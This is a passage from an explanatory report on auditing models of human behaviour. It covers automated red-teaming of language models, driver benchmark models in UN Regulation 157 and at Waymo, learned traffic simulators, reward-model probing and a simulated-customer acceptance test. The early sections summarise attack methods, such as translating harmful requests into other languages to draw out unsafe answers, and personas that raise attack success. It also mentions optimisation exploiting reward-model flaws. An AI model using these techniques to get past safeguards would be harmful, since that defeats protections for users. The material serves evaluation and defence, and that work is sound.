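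Developers can reward novelty directly, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several methods that do. However, software that compares wording can rate a hundred paraphrases of one trick as varied. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) therefore rewards variety in attack style and type of risk. *AutoPI* recommends reporting coverage of attack strategies alongside the success rate, but notes that each study measures coverage against its own list. A system that covers 90% of a short list may be less thorough than one that covers half of a long list.

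Personas are meant to widen the search by varying who is attacking. Deng and colleagues added them to RainbowPlus, a system that combines risk categories with attack styles, and tested the result on six language models. Personas could raise the success rate while keeping the prompts varied, though the gain depended on the persona and the method.

Personas are useful for discovery, but they aren't a representative sample of the public. When the system generates its own personas, it keeps whichever one a judge model considers better suited to altering a given prompt, so the resulting mix reflects usefulness for attack rather than how common such people are. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas only approximate human perspectives, and built a second version in which people write the personas themselves. In a study, 11 practitioners were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when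 they wrote in the first person, a reluctance that a language model playing the same persona may not show.

### Automated and human red teams

On Crucible, people who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. The gap doesn't show how much automation itself helped, because people who can write attack scripts probably know more about security and may be more persistent. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly mostly counted as manual. Manual attackers were also faster on some challenges that needed creative reasoning.

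*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives further reasons for caution. Human competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average human success rate is a poor measure of what skilled attackers can do. Counting attempts is also misleading, because an automated system can easily make thousands.

All these comparisons use goals set in advance. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automation is better at searching a fixed list of harms but can't detect that the list is incomplete. Cryptography researchers had similarly overlooked the main causes of cash-machine fraud. They had concentrated on the mathematics of bank security systems, but a 1993 survey found that almost all the fraud came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures.

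Gaikwad ran a small experiment with 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. An open-weight model gave no unsafe responses in English, but gave 35 in 375 tries across five other languages. Software produced the translations and safety labels, and no native speakers checked them, so the exact rate is doubtful. The experiment tested only harms already in the benchmark, so it shows that a benchmark can miss failures that affect a group of users, but not that people find kinds of harm that automation can't. Once Gaikwad had decided to add the languages, an automated test found the failures in about two hours.

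### Known gaps and unlisted attacks

A taxonomy makes a proxy's threat assumptions explicit, so a reviewer can see that it has no entry for elderly customers or for requests in Yoruba, and ask for a test. A learned attacker has no such list, and its developer may not know which attacks it has stopped generating.

A learned attacker can find techniques that nobody has listed, because training rewards whatever works. But it is limited by the judge that decides what counts as success. The attacker can discover a new way to obtain an account number if the judge recognises the leak. An attack that gets the system to help with a local scam scores zero when the judge can't identify the scam, so training discourages it. Learning can therefore extend a list of techniques more easily than a list of harms. To identify new harms, the developer needs reports from users and evaluators who know the places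 where people will use the system.

A sensible design uses learned attackers and a taxonomy together to discover attacks, and separately uses people's behaviour to estimate how often each kind occurs. These frequencies will change when the defences change. In the bank's example, defending against the elaborate attempts lowered people's success rate from 0.83% to 0.63%. If the people who made those attempts switch to the language that the proxy never tried, the rate falls only to 0.73%, which is half the improvement.

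A quantal response model could predict such switching from how rewarding, difficult and risky each kind of attempt seems to attackers. Its assumptions would be easy to inspect. But in security games, the rewards and penalties are known, while the bank would have to guess what its attackers value and what they know about its defences. Until it has evidence on those points, the bank should use the model to work out a range of possible shifts and test the assistant against each.

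The bank can then check the rate with real attempts after release. If six of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the 95% interval would be about 0.2% to 1.3%. That is wide, but it rules out both of the proxy's estimates, 18% before the fix and 0.055% after it. The bank would also have to look for attempts that its filters missed, since a log of blocked requests contains only the attempts that the filters can already detect.

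## Auditing a human model before relying on it

The person who approves a human model has often had no part in building it. That person can ask for four kinds of evidence:

- readable assumptions, which an outsider can find and dispute
- parameters with plausible values
- correct responses to interventions, so that when someone changes the situation, the predictions change as people's behaviour would
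- a record of validation, which lists the people, tasks and AI systems for which someone has compared the predictions with real behaviour

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, as three models from earlier sections show:

| Model | Readable assumptions | Plausible values | Response to a change | Record of validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot as a delayed amplifier | Yes | Yes | Wrong when the machine changes | One kind of machine |
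| Hybrid model of an oil-well valve | Mostly | Mostly | Wrong in some wells | Six wells in one field |
| Simulated shopper fine-tuned on human conversations | No | None to check | Right direction with a worse assistant | Two assistants |

An auditor needs to both inspect a human model and test it. Someone who only read the amplifier model's equation would approve it, and someone who only tested the shopper might approve the shopper too.

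### A human driver in a regulation

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives a structured human model a role in law. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To determine which collisions are preventable, the regulation uses a simulated "competent and careful human driver" in the same situation. It offers two models of this driver as guidance, and both can only brake. The regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

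Suppose a slower car cuts in from the next lane. The driver in "Performance model 1" responds in three steps:

1. The driver ignores sideways movement of up to 0.375 metres from the centre of the lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. If the cars would collide in less than 2 seconds at their current speeds, braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

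The driver in "Performance model 2" anticipates more and brakes less hard. This driver compares the time the other car needs to move across with the time needed to get past it:

sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + both car lengths) / closing speed + 0.1 s

If this holds and the distance is unsafe, the driver starts braking 0.75 seconds later, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and 4 to 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

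Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Another car, 24 metres ahead in the next lane and travelling at 15 m/s, starts moving sideways into the automated car's lane at 1 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s until either car brakes.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking starts after | 1.53 s | 0.75 s |
| Gap left at that moment | 8.7 m | 16.5 m |
| Gap needed to avoid a collision | 9.5 m | 14.1 m, even at 4 m/s² |
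| Result | Collision at a speed difference of 12 km/h | No collision |

The collision is therefore preventable under only one of the two models. The regulation has a separate formula for cut-ins. When the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the system must avoid the collision if the time to collision is more than v/(2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Here the limit is 1.18 seconds. With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.9 metres wide, the tyre reaches that point after 1.1 seconds, when the time to collision is 1.3 seconds. This is above the limit, so the automated car must avoid a collision that the first model driver could not avoid.

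Anyone with a calculator can check this example and argue about the numbers, which is an advantage of a readable model. Real drivers may still behave differently, even though each number looks plausible.

### How real drivers compare

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from the record and let each model take over.

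Model 1 braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 cases where it braked, and half a second later at the median. It crashed in three cases. With no braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash. Model 2 never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 cases, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one case it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

Olleja and colleagues argue that neither model accounts for urgency. Model 1 uses a fixed 1.15 seconds for perceiving a risk and responding. In that time, a car drifting across at 0.5 m/s moves about 0.6 metres, while one swerving at 1.5 m/s moves about 1.7 metres and may already be in the way. All three crashes involved fast sideways movement.

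Model 2 has the opposite problem. Suppose the slower car is 50 metres ahead and drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s. It would take 5.3 seconds to move into the driver's path, but the formula allows 6.0 seconds to pass it if both cars are 4.5 metres long, so the model driver brakes. A real driver would probably wait to see whether the drift continued.

If the benchmark driver reacts too slowly, regulators may approve an automated car that crashes where people would not. If the benchmark driver brakes too early, regulators may require the car to avoid collisions that no person could have prevented.

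The sample contained only near-crashes, so it leaves out any cases where a real driver crashed and model 1 would not have. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were probably no more careful than average. A competent and careful driver should have reacted sooner than they did, which makes model 1's delay look worse.

A record of validation might have made the problem obvious. The only earlier assessment that Olleja and colleagues found, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, used ordinary motorway driving, but the regulation uses the models to judge emergencies.

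### Reference drivers that react to urgency

Waymo, which develops driverless cars, uses a reference driver whose response time varies. It is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". As *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains, its response time is a straight-line function of how long the surprising event takes to unfold:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

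With an invented intercept of 0.3 seconds and a slope of 0.7, the driver responds in 0.65 seconds to an event that unfolds in half a second, and in 1.7 seconds to one that takes two seconds. Researchers fitted the formula to people who were watching the road. Users still have to decide when the event began. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) places that moment at the first surprising evidence of a conflict, since real traffic rarely provides a clear starting signal. Waymo acknowledges that some applications of NIEON need expert judgment.

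Waymo requires its cars to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON within each group of scenarios, so good results with other cars can't hide poor results with cyclists. To check that the scenarios are difficult enough to be informative, Waymo's testers change NIEON's response time in steps and add scenarios if the collision rate doesn't change significantly. Someone auditing a simulated customer could similarly make a booking agent worse on purpose and check that its score falls.

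NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk in reconstructions of fatal crashes where it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. This supports its use as a demanding benchmark, but Waymo chooses the intercept, which determines how demanding it is. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents a newer driver model, also had four Waymo employees among its authors. Developers often know most about these models, but an outside auditor should be able to change the parameters and rerun the comparison.

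### Learned drivers and missing accidents

Developers also test automated cars among simulated drivers trained on traffic recordings. Many benchmarks let the learned model control every vehicle, including the automated car, and measure how closely the result resembles the recording. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the automated car depart from the recording, for example by turning a different way or slowing down. It counts collisions with the automated car across 2,636 such scenarios, and its reactive test includes only those where the simulated driver was at fault.

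| Learned model | Collisions per scenario when it controls every vehicle | Collisions per scenario when the automated car departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK, a further-trained version of SMART | 0.010 | 0.143 |

SMART and CATK are far better than MTR on the first measure, but all three are almost equal on the second. CATK's extra training made it more realistic but no better at reacting. Some increase in collisions was inevitable because Zhang and colleagues chose scenarios that create conflicts. Replaying the recorded traffic unchanged caused a collision in 83% of them. The study also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of the remaining collisions real drivers would have avoided.

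Simulated drivers that follow rules can react worse than learned ones. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), drivers that followed a standard rule responded only to the vehicle directly ahead, reacted late in complex traffic and hit the automated car more often than learned drivers did.

A learned model can also fail because of what its training data leaves out. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two models, Vista and GEM, that generate video of what will happen next on the road. Their training recordings almost always ended safely. The researchers gave them 100 real scenes from half a second before a collision, and the models generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of them. In one scene, an approaching van disappeared from Vista's video.

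A new model that had also trained on accident videos generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. It generated false collisions in 8% of ordinary clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for the other two. The comparison favours the new model somewhat, because its training videos came from that collection. But it also did better than Vista with a research van and a pedestrian dummy, which were new to both models. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model's predictions led to a decision to brake every time, compared with 30% of the time for Vista's.

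An auditor should ask which outcomes the training records could not contain. For instance, a shop's chat logs may omit customers who gave up and phoned instead.

### When the learned part takes over

Hotvedt and colleagues, who built the hybrid valve model, call such a model physically interpretable only if its output behaves as known physical principles require and every parameter that represents a physical quantity has a feasible value.

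The paper concludes that its hybrid models remained interpretable in real wells, but the models whose learned valve area fell to zero fail the first condition. The second condition is also weaker than it seems, because an estimate can be feasible simply because it never moved from its assumed value, as happened with water density.

A customer model can meet the second condition and still be misleading. Suppose a builder adds a neural network's correction to a simple rule for the log odds that a customer leaves:

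log odds of leaving = 0.30 × number of questions + correction

A reviewer who reads the rule's parameter of 0.30 will conclude that each question raises the odds of leaving by 35%. But if the network also receives the number of questions the agent has asked as an input, it may learn a correction that falls by 0.28 per question. The net effect is then 0.02 per question, which raises the odds by only 2%. The rule is still readable and its parameter plausible, but the rule no longer describes how the model behaves.

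Parameter recovery can show before training that the data won't separate the rule from the network's correction. After training, an auditor can change only the number of questions and compare the model's full response with the rule's. The auditor should also check how well the model predicts without the correction. If nearly all the accuracy comes from the network, the auditor should treat the whole model as a black box.

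### Probing a reward model

Testing a human model has a clear advantage over reading it, because testing works on any model and measures the whole system, including the learned parts. A reward model is especially easy to test, since it scores any answer within moments.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this exhaustively for very short answers. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit. The researchers had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to value-laden questions. This revealed behavior that they could not have found by reading the Bradley-Terry formula. Models built for similar purposes differed considerably, and the scores depended on how the question was framed. The models also overvalued common tokens, and some showed biases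 concerning particular social groups.

The method covers every one-token answer, but real answers are longer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers. A high score for a single word also doesn't show how the model will score a paragraph containing that word.

For longer answers, auditors need a hypothesis about what might go wrong, such as the bias towards agreement that Shapira and colleagues looked for. They can test for other biases by changing only an answer's length, dialect or confidence. Such tests can miss a bias that nobody thought of.

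Random testing also gives too little protection against optimisation. Suppose one answer in 3,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. A random test of 1,000 answers has a 72% chance of missing every such answer. If a developer then generates 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 96% chance of being bad. The auditor should therefore optimise against the reward model at least as hard as the developer will, then have careful judges read the winning answers.

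Probing measures what a reward model scores highly, but not whether people agree with those scores. An unusual score could be an error or an accurate record of what the model's judges wanted, and auditors need new human judgments to determine which.

### An acceptance procedure

An airline wants to use the simulated customer described earlier to decide whether to release a new booking agent. The customer starts with five units of patience and loses one for each new question and two for each repeated one. Ordinary code tracks the remaining patience, and a language model detects the repeats. The figures below are invented.

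The builder first documents the assumptions, listing each number and its source, the parts a language model handles, and the decision the simulation will inform. The builder also includes a sensitivity analysis showing which starting values for patience would reverse that decision. If the starting value of five units is a guess, the builder should state that in the document.

Next come intervention tests. The auditor writes down what the rule predicts before running them:

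| Intervention | Share of customers who should leave | Share who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Four new questions | 0% | 0% |
| Three new questions and one repeated | 100% | 90% |
| The same, with starting patience of six | 0% | 0% |
| Four new questions, asked rudely | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows that the language model misses one repeated question in ten, so some customers keep a unit of patience that they should have lost. The builder has to fix the detector and run the test again. In the last row, the program follows its rule exactly, but the rule is probably wrong because it doesn't account for rudeness. An auditor could use COGENT's editable modules to run similar tests on memory or attention.

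The third stage tests the model on held-out conditions. The airline has records from ten earlier agents. The builder leaves out one agent at a time, estimates the patience values from the other nine and predicts what share of customers gave up on the omitted agent. The auditor sets a maximum error of five percentage points for each agent before the test. Nine predictions fall within this limit, but the prediction for an agent that often refused refunds is off by 15 points. The auditor can still approve the simulated customer for testing agents that rarely refuse refunds, just as the United Nations regulation limits automated lane keeping to certain roads.

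The next step is to spot-check the simulation against real people. In long-run records, the current agent completes 54% of bookings, and the simulation predicts 66% for the new one. The airline gives the new agent to 200 randomly chosen customers, and 118 of them (59%) complete a booking. The 95% interval runs from 52% to 66%, so the new agent may be no better than the current one. If the rate stayed at 59%, the airline would need about 400 customers to rule that out. The auditor should also read the conversations where customers left, because they may reveal causes, such as rudeness, that the rule omits.

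Finally, the approval lists the conditions that end it:

- The builder changes the rule, the prompt or the language model. In the τ-bench retail tests, changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to nine points.
- The airline wants to test an agent that often refuses requests or differs in some other way from those in the validation record.
- The airline starts serving a new group of customers.
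- The real completion rate differs from the simulated one by more than five points in any month.
- Someone starts training an agent against the simulated customer, since training can exploit mistakes that ordinary testing rarely encounters.

The regulation for automated cars provides for a software identification number that ties an approval to particular software, and countries must notify one another when they withdraw an approval. The airline can likewise number each version of the simulated customer and record that number with every test result. If a version loses its approval, staff can find the release decisions that relied on it and repeat the tests with real customers.
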